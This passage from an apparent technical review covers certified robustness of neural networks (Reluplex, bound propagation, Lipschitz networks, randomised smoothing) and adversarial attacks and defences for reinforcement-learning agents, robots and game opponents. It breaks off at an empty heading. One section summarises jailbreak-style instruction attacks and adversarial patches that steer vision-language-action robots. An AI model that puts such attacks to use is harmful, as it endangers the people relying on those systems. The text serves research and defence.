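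Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at the stated ε. It is a lower limit on true robust accuracy, because a method may fail to find a proof even where the network is robust. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, as *LiST* (2026) notes. If the strongest attack leaves 7,000 of 10,000 images correctly classified and a verifier certifies 5,500 of them, true robust accuracy is between 55% and 70%. Nobody knows whether the 1,500 images that withstood the attack but were not certified have adversarial examples.

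Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a network can be robust or certifiable without being both. Adversarial training may produce a network that is very hard to fool but too complicated to prove anything about. For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the decision boundary is a certificate, but that distance may be tiny. Guarantees also differ in strength. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, divide methods into those that give a definite yes or no, those that give bounds, and those that give only a statistical guarantee.

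### Exact answers with Reluplex

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) sought a definite yes-or-no answer for networks whose hidden neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. A ReLU is active when it passes its input on unchanged and inactive when it outputs 0. If we fix which neurons are active, the network is linear, and a standard linear-programming method can check whether any allowed input changes the answer. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

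Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear programming, as follows:

1. Write the network as linear equations, and add the failure to look for, such as an input within ε that gets a different label.
2. Give each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and allow them to disagree for now.
3. Repair the violated limits and the disagreeing ReLUs one at a time by adjusting the variables.
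4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive.
5. Tighten the limits on each variable along the way. A neuron whose input must be positive is always active, so it needs no split.
6. Stop when all the variables agree, which gives a counterexample, or when every case ends in a contradiction, which proves that no counterexample exists.

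Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. But no such method is likely to be fast on every network, because Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Their proof builds networks that evaluate logical formulas. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 if any of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU can compute "or". A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore quickly solve a class of logic problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

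### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

The main test of Reluplex was on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, rather than on an image classifier. The system's developers had stored its decisions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and a prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network is a small policy with 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It receives the distance and direction of an intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft, and it scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a failure in an encounter that was not simulated.

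These are some of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked.

| Property | Networks | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
| Never "clear of conflict" with the intruder directly ahead (two versions) | 42 each | Proved | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| "Strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
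| No strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer in time | – |
| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large | 1 | Counterexample found | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

Reluplex also searched for adversarial examples around five inputs to one network, using L-infinity budgets from 0.01 to 0.1. For one input, it found an adversarial example within 0.05 in 24 seconds and took 10 minutes to prove that there was none within 0.025. For another, proving that there was none took 6 seconds at 0.01 and 4 hours at 0.1.

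Each of these proofs covers a single decision. They don't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. Guarantees about an agent's total reward came later and use other methods.

Exact verification has been hard to extend to large networks. *Conv-Reluplex* applies it to convolutional networks, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had scaled to networks with more than about 100,000 neuron activations. Even networks of that size needed special training that limited what they could learn.

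### Pushing bounds through the layers

A method that needs less computation calculates a range containing every value each neuron could take under the allowed perturbations, using the ranges for one layer to calculate those for the next. If these ranges guarantee that the correct label scores higher than every other label, no allowed perturbation can change the answer. Otherwise, the method is inconclusive.

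Suppose a network has one input x, which is originally 0 and may change by up to 1 in either direction. Its two hidden neurons compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the correct label leads by 1.2 − a − b. Since a + b equals |x|, which is at most 1, the lead is always at least 0.2, so no allowed change to x can change the network's answer.

Interval analysis bounds a and b separately, with each between 0 and 1. The lowest calculated lead is therefore 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8, so the method rejects the network even though it is safe. The lead can't be that low, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

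A linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, x) never rises above the straight line joining its two ends, so

a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding these gives a + b ≤ 1. The lead is therefore at least 0.2, which proves that the network is safe.

Linear bounds are exact here but usually become loose in deeper networks. At x = 0, a is 0 but its linear upper bound is 0.5, and later layers can magnify this gap. A verifier can remove the gap by splitting the problem again, because when x is positive, a equals x and b equals 0.

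The leading verifiers combine the two ideas. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the program α,β-CROWN won that year's contest. It calculates linear bounds on a graphics processor, tightens them by gradient ascent, and splits the cases that remain. The contest's benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks.

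Rounding is a problem for all these tools. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not provide a strict guarantee. Ladner and colleagues note that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its results. An input very close to the decision boundary may therefore get different labels from different software.

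### Networks with limited sensitivity

Another way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the network's scores can change. If L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, no L2 perturbation smaller than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

can change the answer. The bounds that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet multiply to about 790,000, so even a lead of 10 would certify a distance of less than 0.00001.

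Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can lengthen a change to its input, which makes L at most 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths. With a lead of 0.2, no change smaller than 0.14 can then alter the answer. Calculating this distance takes one run of the network, but training still has to produce large leads. Brau and colleagues add that the standard attention layer in transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant, so this method requires a different attention layer.

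In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) replaced convolutions with shifts of the image's features, which also preserve lengths. Keeping the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training made it practical to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a certificate without analysing the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs an ordinary classifier f on many noisy copies of the image, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier, but f itself may remain easy to fool.

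Suppose f gives the top label to a share p of the noisy copies of x. An attacker who adds δ to x shifts every noisy copy by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the distributions of noisy copies before and after the shift overlap heavily, so the top label's share cannot fall far below p.

To find out how much it could lose, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst possible f that gives the top label a share p around x. It turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to δ. For the top label to have a share p, that boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The attacker has to cross it to take away the majority, so the smoothed answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

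R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. With p = 0.9, R falls to 0.64. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the linear classifier fails just beyond R. The proof holds for any f, so it applies to networks of any size.

The exact value of p is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues use a lower bound in its place. They guess the top label from 100 noisy copies, then calculate the bound from the share of another 100,000 copies that get that label. If about 99,100 of the 100,000 do, the lower bound is 0.99. They set the confidence level at 99.9%, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the lower bound is not above one half, the procedure gives no certificate.

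Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds in 2019. Predicting its label without a certificate needed only 100 copies of the picture and took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure gave no answer for 12% of the pictures.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, which gives R = 3.81σ, or 1.91 when σ is 0.5. Ten times as many samples would raise this maximum radius only to 2.17.

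More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has an L2 length of about 194, far more than any radius certified at that noise level. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images. More recent systems remove the noise with a diffusion model, so they can use a classifier trained on clean images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues found that the diffusion model's errors make the denoised images differ from clean ones. They trained the classifier on the most damaging of these errors.

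### Certified accuracies

The table compares the smoothed classifiers of 2019 with LipNeXt. All the radii are L2 distances, for pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Radius | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | Smoothing, 2019 | 77% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Smoothing, 2019 | 66% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
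| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | Smoothing, 2019 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Smoothing, 2019 | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | Smoothing, 2019 | 44% | 19% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt has the best results among methods whose certificates have no chance of error. On CIFAR-10, where it also trained on generated images, it certifies more images at a radius of 0.28 than the old smoothed classifier did at 0.25. On ImageNet it is still well behind the 2019 smoothing results, though that test used only 500 images. Its lead over earlier networks of the same kind depends on the radius. The previous best at 1.0 was 14.2%, but at 0.14 an earlier network had reached 40.7% using generated images.

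Smoothing has also improved since 2019. Hedayatnia and colleagues reported the highest L2 certified accuracies up to then on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Limits of the guarantee

The certified radii are small. On ImageNet, an L2 distance of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full brightness range, or 1,000 pixels by eight levels each. A sticker or printed patch easily exceeds that.

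A certificate for one norm may also be of little use for another. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 length far greater than any CIFAR-10 radius in the table. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that length can reach 12.2. Cohen and colleagues proved that Gaussian noise certifies an L2 ball and nothing larger, unless more is known about f. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing with other kinds of noise, which can certify regions of other shapes.

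Each certificate covers only the area around one input. Even if 60% of a test set was certified, a user has to run the procedure on each new photograph to find out whether it can be certified too. Proving robustness around all inputs is much harder, and Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks. With smoothing, an attacker can stay inside the certified radius and still push the top label's share down to just over one half. In theory the smoothed answer does not change, but a procedure with a limited number of samples will often return no answer.

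A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 labels 99% of noisy copies of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the wrong answer gets the same certified radius of 1.16 as a correct one would.

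## Perturbing what a game-playing or control agent observes

A policy that plays a video game from the screen does much the same job as an image classifier, since it takes in pixels and picks one of a few options. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested whether attacks on classifiers also work on such policies. They used co-author Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method.

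### The first attacks on Atari agents

The attacked agents played four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each had been trained with one of three learning algorithms. Deep Q-learning (DQN) trains a network to estimate each action's Q-value, the total reward expected if the agent takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The other two algorithms, TRPO and A3C, train a network that gives each action a probability. Each network's input was the last four frames in greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1.

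The fast gradient sign method needs a correct label, which a game doesn't provide, so Huang and colleagues used the agent's preferred action instead, assuming that a well-trained agent usually prefers a good one. They then perturbed every input to make that action less likely. DQN agents always take the action with the highest Q-value, and the gradient of that rule is zero almost everywhere. For these agents, the attack converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax function before computing the gradient.

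Perturbations with an L-infinity budget of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more in many cases. Agents trained with all three algorithms were vulnerable, DQN agents most of all. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, so an ordinary image file would round it away. The attacker therefore has to alter the input values after the program has converted the screen for the network.

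The researchers also let the attacker concentrate the same total change on a few pixels. Changing 28,224 values by 0.001 each adds up to about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. For a given ε, this version did the most damage. In one Pong example, the best perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the DQN agent missed the real ball and lost the point. A person might have followed the fake ball too, so this attack is weaker evidence of a flaw peculiar to networks than the faint perturbation is.

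Huang and colleagues then tested attackers who knew less. The first knew the game, the learning algorithm and the network's design, but not the initial random weights, so this attacker trained a separate agent and used its gradients. The second did not know the algorithm either and used an agent trained with a different one. Each loss of knowledge weakened the attack, but even the second attacker significantly lowered the scores in most games, especially with larger perturbations. When the attacker could concentrate the change on a few pixels, using a different algorithm barely weakened the attack in most cases.

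### Choosing when to attack

An attack on a classifier succeeds or fails on one image, while an attack on an agent can affect a long series of decisions. If an attack has a 1% chance of causing a fatal mistake at each step, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. But many mistakes are harmless. For example, a Pong agent can move its paddle the wrong way while the ball is at the far end of the screen and still have time to recover.

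Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested less frequent attacks on an A3C agent playing Pong. Perturbing every tenth frame had little effect. They then perturbed a frame only when the agent's value function, its estimate of future reward, rose above a threshold, which happens when the agent is close to winning a point. This was much more effective, even though it altered about 120 frames per game, compared with 125 when perturbing every tenth frame. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between worked as well as computing one for every frame. This reduces the computation needed, but the attack still alters every frame.

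Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, chose the moments differently. They measured how strongly the agent preferred its best action to its worst:

c(s) = highest action probability − lowest action probability.

When c is close to zero, the agent rates all its actions about equally, so a wrong one does little harm. The attacker waits until c exceeds a threshold and then uses Carlini and Wagner's attack to make the agent take the action it rates lowest. Across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score on average as much as attacking all of them. Lin and colleagues found DQN agents more vulnerable than A3C agents except in Pong, where Huang and colleagues had found DQN agents especially vulnerable.

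A later attack, described in *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019), needed only the agent's action probabilities for any input the attacker chose, not its weights. It selected which pixels to change using a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best of many random attempts. In Breakout, changing one pixel per frame substantially lowered the scores of agents trained with each of the four algorithms tested, and attacking about 1% of the frames was enough to defeat the DQN agent.

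### Steering the agent

An agent's actions determine what it sees next, so an attacker can also try to lead it somewhere. Lin and colleagues called this the enchanting attack. It works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict future frames of the game from the current frames and a series of actions.
2. Sample 2,000 series of actions, predict where each would lead, and keep the 400 that end closest to the target. Sample new series that resemble those, and repeat.
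3. Perturb the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best series.
4. Observe the new state and plan again from there.

In three of the five games, the agent ended up close to the target more than 70% of the time when the target was up to 40 steps away. The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the frame predictions were less accurate. Lin and colleagues made their targets by playing random actions from the starting point, so they knew each target was reachable, but they did not show that an attacker could steer an agent into any particular disaster.

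Steering matters because the most harmful perturbation for one action may not be the most harmful for the whole game. Suppose an agent at a junction normally earns 10 points by going straight on. Turning left earns nothing. Turning right earns 5 points but leads past a pit, which the agent normally avoids because it loses 100 points if it falls in. The agent estimates that turning left is the worst choice, so an attacker who picks the worst action at each step sends it left, and it earns 10 points fewer than normal. An attacker who plans ahead sends it right, then perturbs its view again at the edge of the pit so that it falls in. The agent ends with −95 points, 105 fewer than normal.

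### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this problem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* by adding an attacker to the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In the standard model, the agent sees a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward R and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The attacker replaces s with a false observation ŝ from an allowed set B(s), such as all states within ε of s. The agent chooses its action from ŝ, but the next state depends on that action and the true state s.

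For a fixed policy π, the total reward the agent can expect from s under the worst attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term V(s′) makes the attacker plan ahead, because it includes what later attacks can achieve. In a small environment, one can compute V by starting from any guess and applying the formula repeatedly until the values converge.

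Choosing false observations is an ordinary decision process for the attacker. Its action is the false observation, its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the agent is part of its environment. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore train the attacker. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trained a neural network attacker this way. The training required running the agent many times, but no access to the agent's weights or gradients.

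The defender's problem is harder. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is best from every state. But in 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that when an attacker controls the observations, a policy that randomizes its actions can beat every deterministic one, and there may be no policy that is best from every state.

An example from the 2021 paper shows that an agent can have this weakness without using a neural network. The agent crosses a small grid using an exact table of the best move for each cell, and the attacker can shift the agent's apparent position by one cell. The best attack makes the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. Researchers try to keep image perturbations small enough that the correct label stays the same, but in a grid even a one-cell shift can change the correct move. A policy that also used its past observations and actions almost eliminated the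 attack's effect.

### How much a planned attack lowers the reward

Most tests of these methods use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to make jointed bodies run. The agent observes a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, with 11 numbers for a one-legged hopper and 111 for a four-legged "ant". The attacker may change each scaled number by up to ε. The agent earns reward mainly by moving forward.

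When the observation is an image, the learned attacker would have to output thousands of pixel values at every step. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by splitting the attacker into two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides how the victim's action should change. An "actor", which needs access to the victim's weights, then computes a perturbation that pushes the victim that way, much like a targeted attack on a classifier. The director has far less to learn because an Atari game has at most 18 actions.

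The table shows the average reward of agents that PPO, a common learning algorithm, had trained without any defence.

| Attack | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker, ε = 0.05 | Ant, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,261 |
| Largest change to the current action | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,759 |
| Learned attacker | 636 | 1,086 | −872 |
| Director and actor | 160 | 804 | −2,580 |

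The negative rewards mean the attacker did more than stop the ant. In the 2021 experiments, the learned attack made it run the wrong way. On Pong, the director and actor reduced a DQN agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst, with a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of a brightness level. At that budget, the attack Huang and colleagues had used reduced the score to −10, and the learned attacker that had to output whole images reduced it only to 20.

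### Training agents to resist

Adversarial training, the most successful defence for image classifiers, at first made agents worse. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents while attacking half of their steps. The hopper's reward without any attack fell from 3,168 to 174, and a simulated humanoid's fell from 5,271 to 234. An agent gathers its own training data, so one that keeps falling over because of the attacks probably sees too few successes to learn from. Kos and Song had better results training a Pong agent normally before exposing it to attacks, but they tested it only against the fast gradient sign method, so their result is weak evidence of robustness.

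Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the observations clean during training and added a penalty to the training loss:

κ · Σₛ max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)).

D measures how much the agent's action probabilities change when it sees ŝ instead of s, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. Like the second term of TRADES, the penalty encourages consistency. To find the worst ŝ, they used either noisy gradient steps or the kind of bounds that verifiers compute layer by layer through a network.

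They justified the penalty with a theorem. The reward that the best attacker can take away is at most

2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest single reward) · (largest change in the action probabilities).

The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the first two factors multiply to about 19,800, but the total discounted reward can never differ by more than 200 times the largest single reward. The theorem is therefore informative only if an attack changes the action probabilities by less than about 1%. It explains why smoothness should help, but it doesn't predict how much reward a trained agent will keep.

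The penalty worked much better in tests than the bound would suggest. It raised the humanoid's reward from 884 to 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks, and from 5,271 to 6,624 without an attack. A Pong agent with the DQN version of the penalty kept its perfect score of 21 under projected gradient descent with a budget of 1/255, while the undefended agent scored −21. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) later used Carlini and Wagner's attack to change individual actions of such agents in other Atari games within the same budget. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because changing one action doesn't necessarily lower the score. Korkmaz also found that the perturbations that fooled the defended agents were smoother than those that fooled undefended agents, which suggests that training had changed which perturbations the agents were sensitive to,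 as well as making them less sensitive.

A smooth network still doesn't help an agent whose plan is fragile, like the one on the grid. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the agent and a learned attacker in turns, holding one fixed while the other improved. They gave the agent a memory, because past observations can reveal that the current one is false. They got the best results when they also added the smoothness penalty.

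Sun and colleagues tested these agents with their director and actor, then trained new agents in the same alternating way against the stronger attack.

| Training | Ant: no attack | Ant: learned attacker | Ant: director and actor | Hopper: no attack | Hopper: learned attacker | Hopper: director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 | 3,167 | 636 | 160 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 | 3,705 | 1,076 | 856 |
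| Alternating, with memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Alternating against director and actor | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 | 3,449 | 1,529 | 2,521 |

The ant agent that earned a reward of 3,765 under the strongest attack of early 2021 earned only 220 under one published a few months later. Image defences had also lost their reported robustness to later attacks. The hopper agent in the last row of the table did worse against the older attack than against the one it had trained on, so agents, like image classifiers, need to be tested against several attacks.

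### Certificates on the total reward

Verifiers and smoothing can prove that an agent's action at one step will not change. If the proof holds at every step, the total reward cannot change either. But a single step without a proof leaves the total reward without a guarantee, even if the action there hardly matters. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certified the total reward directly and let individual actions change.

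Their agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. The attacker has one L2 budget B for the whole game and may spend it on whichever frames matter most. The proof for classifiers doesn't carry over unchanged, because the attacker can watch how the agent responded to earlier noise and adapt. Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting gives no advantage in the worst case. For any attacker, there is a possible game in which spending the whole budget on one number in the first observation does at least as much harm. If the agent reaches a target score with probability p when nobody attacks, it therefore still reaches it with probability at least

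Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, the guarantee is 91% for B = 0.2 and 63% for B = 0.4. In Pong and Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the guaranteed average reward was higher than the average reward of undefended agents under an actual attack.

These budgets are small because they cover a whole game. Changing all 28,224 values in one input by 0.001 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.17. Over 1,000 inputs, the length is 5.3, which is far beyond what noise with σ = 0.2 can certify. More noise would allow a larger budget, but the agent has to play well with the noise added.

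Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, instead gave the attacker a budget ε at every step. For games without randomness, they calculated which actions an attacker could force at each step, followed every resulting branch of the game, and took the lowest final score as the guarantee, though the number of branches can grow very quickly. They applied this certificate and two others to agents trained with nine methods. On Freeway, where the agent guides a chicken across a road, the guarantee often equalled the score under an actual attack, so it could not have been higher. On Pong, the branching method gave a guarantee above zero only for small budgets. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) returned to agents with noisy observations and used optimisation to bound their average total reward directly.

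### Disturbing forces and robust control

Control engineers were designing for the worst case long before anyone attacked a neural network. H-infinity control, which dates from the 1980s, treats everything the designer doesn't know, such as gusts of wind or errors in the model of a motor, as a disturbance w chosen by an opponent. It looks for a controller that guarantees

total squared error ≤ k² · total squared size of w

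for every possible w, with k as small as possible. The limit on the disturbance plays a similar role to ε, but the disturbance acts on the machine itself and need not affect what the controller sees.

In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui described robust Markov decision processes, which apply the same idea to sequences of decisions. The agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities are the worst for it within an allowed set. If those probabilities can vary independently for each state and action, there is a policy that is best from every state, and standard methods can find it. That guarantee no longer holds when an attacker controls what the agent observes.

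In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lerrel Pinto and colleagues combined this line of work with neural networks, citing H-infinity control as their inspiration. They trained a MuJoCo agent alongside a second network that pushed on the agent's body (the hopper's foot, for example) and earned reward when the agent did badly. They wanted agents that would still work if the real robot's mass or friction differed from the simulation, and the trained agents did handle such differences better.

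This looks like the alternating training of 2021, and Zhang and colleagues cite it as earlier work. They point out that an agent facing a fixed opponent that pushes it still sees the true state, so it has an ordinary decision process to solve. If the opponent falsifies its observations, the agent has to infer the true state from its history, which is much harder. Learning to withstand a push also does not make a network less sensitive to small errors in its input.

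### Driving systems and robots that follow instructions

Newer driving systems and robots use much larger networks. Attacks on them have moved back towards changes a person could make, such as the patch that misled the driving planner in *Off the Rails*.

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, presented in 2025, Taowen Wang and colleagues attacked such models by placing a small, colourful patch in the camera's view. They designed the patch either to disturb the arm's movements or to steer them. In simulation, the attacks lowered the success rate on some tasks by up to 100%.

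An attacker can also target the instruction. *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (2025), by Eliot Jones and colleagues, adapted attacks that make chatbots ignore their safety training. Text added once, at the start of a task, could make common models produce any action the attacker wanted, and the effect often lasted for many steps. Such an attack has no equivalent of ε and doesn't require altering any images.

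### Removing the agent's actions

Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, removes some of the agent's legal actions before it chooses one and leaves its observations unchanged. A broken motor can limit a robot in a similar way, as can the withdrawal of a software interface that a program uses. The attacker uses reinforcement learning to learn which action to remove in each situation, and the agent continues to train without being told that any actions are missing.

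Most of the tests used Leduc poker, a small game with six cards and three actions, and enlarged versions of it. In the largest, with 40 cards, a DQN agent lost 0.09 per hand without an attack, 0.63 when actions were removed at random and 3.00 when the attacker chose which to remove. In ordinary Leduc poker, Kujur also compared attacks that affected the same number of situations. The agent lost 2.32 when the attacker chose the situations and 1.03 when they were random. It still lost 1.71 when the attacker could not see its private card.

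In a chase on a 5-by-5 grid, the agent's average reward fell from 0.70 to −0.58. Always removing the move "up" had no effect because the agent found another route, so the attacker had to choose which move to remove in each position. In a fourth setting, where two agents collected resources, the attacker did little better than chance.

Further training did not help the poker agents recover. This is not very surprising, because a player who can't fold a bad hand will lose money however well they play. The losses are therefore better evidence of which decisions matter in the game than of any flaw in the agent's network.

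### Can an attacker edit the inputs?

Most of these experiments make the strange assumption that an attacker can rewrite the agent's observations at every step but can't change anything else. A camera that records whole brightness levels can't produce a perturbation smaller than one level, so the attacker would have to be inside the agent's software, where they could usually change its actions directly. Qu and colleagues consider attacks on every pixel of every frame too demanding to have much practical relevance. They suggest medicine as a more realistic case, because someone may have time to alter a scan between when it is taken and when it is acted on.

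Researchers also defend the assumption by treating the attacker as a stand-in for the worst possible sensor error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that hits a wall because its GPS position is slightly wrong. This is a good reason to want a certificate, because an agent that withstands the worst error within a budget will also withstand every smaller one. But it gives little reason to expect disasters from ordinary noise. Random errors reduced the undefended ant's reward from 5,687 to 5,261, while a learned attack with the same budget made it run backwards.

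Patches and written instructions don't require access to the agent's software, but a patch has to keep working as the robot or car moves. In a game with several players, an attacker who joins as a player needs neither software access nor a patch, because their legal moves change what the victim sees.

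## Defeating an agent through an opponent's actions

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied an attacker who controls the other player in a two-player game and can change what the victim observes only by making legal moves. They point out that a pedestrian can affect what a self-driving car's camera records, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Their attack has no perturbation budget, so it avoids the criticism that real attackers don't keep their changes within a norm bound. They call a policy trained to beat one particular victim an adversarial policy.

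### A frozen victim is part of the environment

The attacker can play against the victim as often as they like, but never sees its weights or activations. The victim's weights stay fixed, which Gleave and colleagues consider realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

Fixing the victim makes the attacker's problem much simpler. In a two-player Markov game, the next state s′ depends on the current state s, the attacker's action a and the victim's action b. If the victim follows a fixed policy π, the attacker faces the transition probabilities

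T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

The sum averages over the victim's actions, which leaves an ordinary one-player decision process, like the one faced by attackers who learn to falsify observations. For example, if a goalkeeper dives left 70% of the time, a kicker can treat the dive as a random event and learn to shoot right. Even an attacker who knows the rules of the game has to learn T′ by playing, because T′ depends on π.

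### A blocker that never stands up

The victims were simulated robots that Trapit Bansal and colleagues had trained in 2018 by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents. Each robot observed its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. Each attacker received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing.

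In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games and the adversarial one won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper also won without standing up.

The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a player who falls over loses, so the attacker couldn't lie down and instead learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won.

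### What the controls rule out

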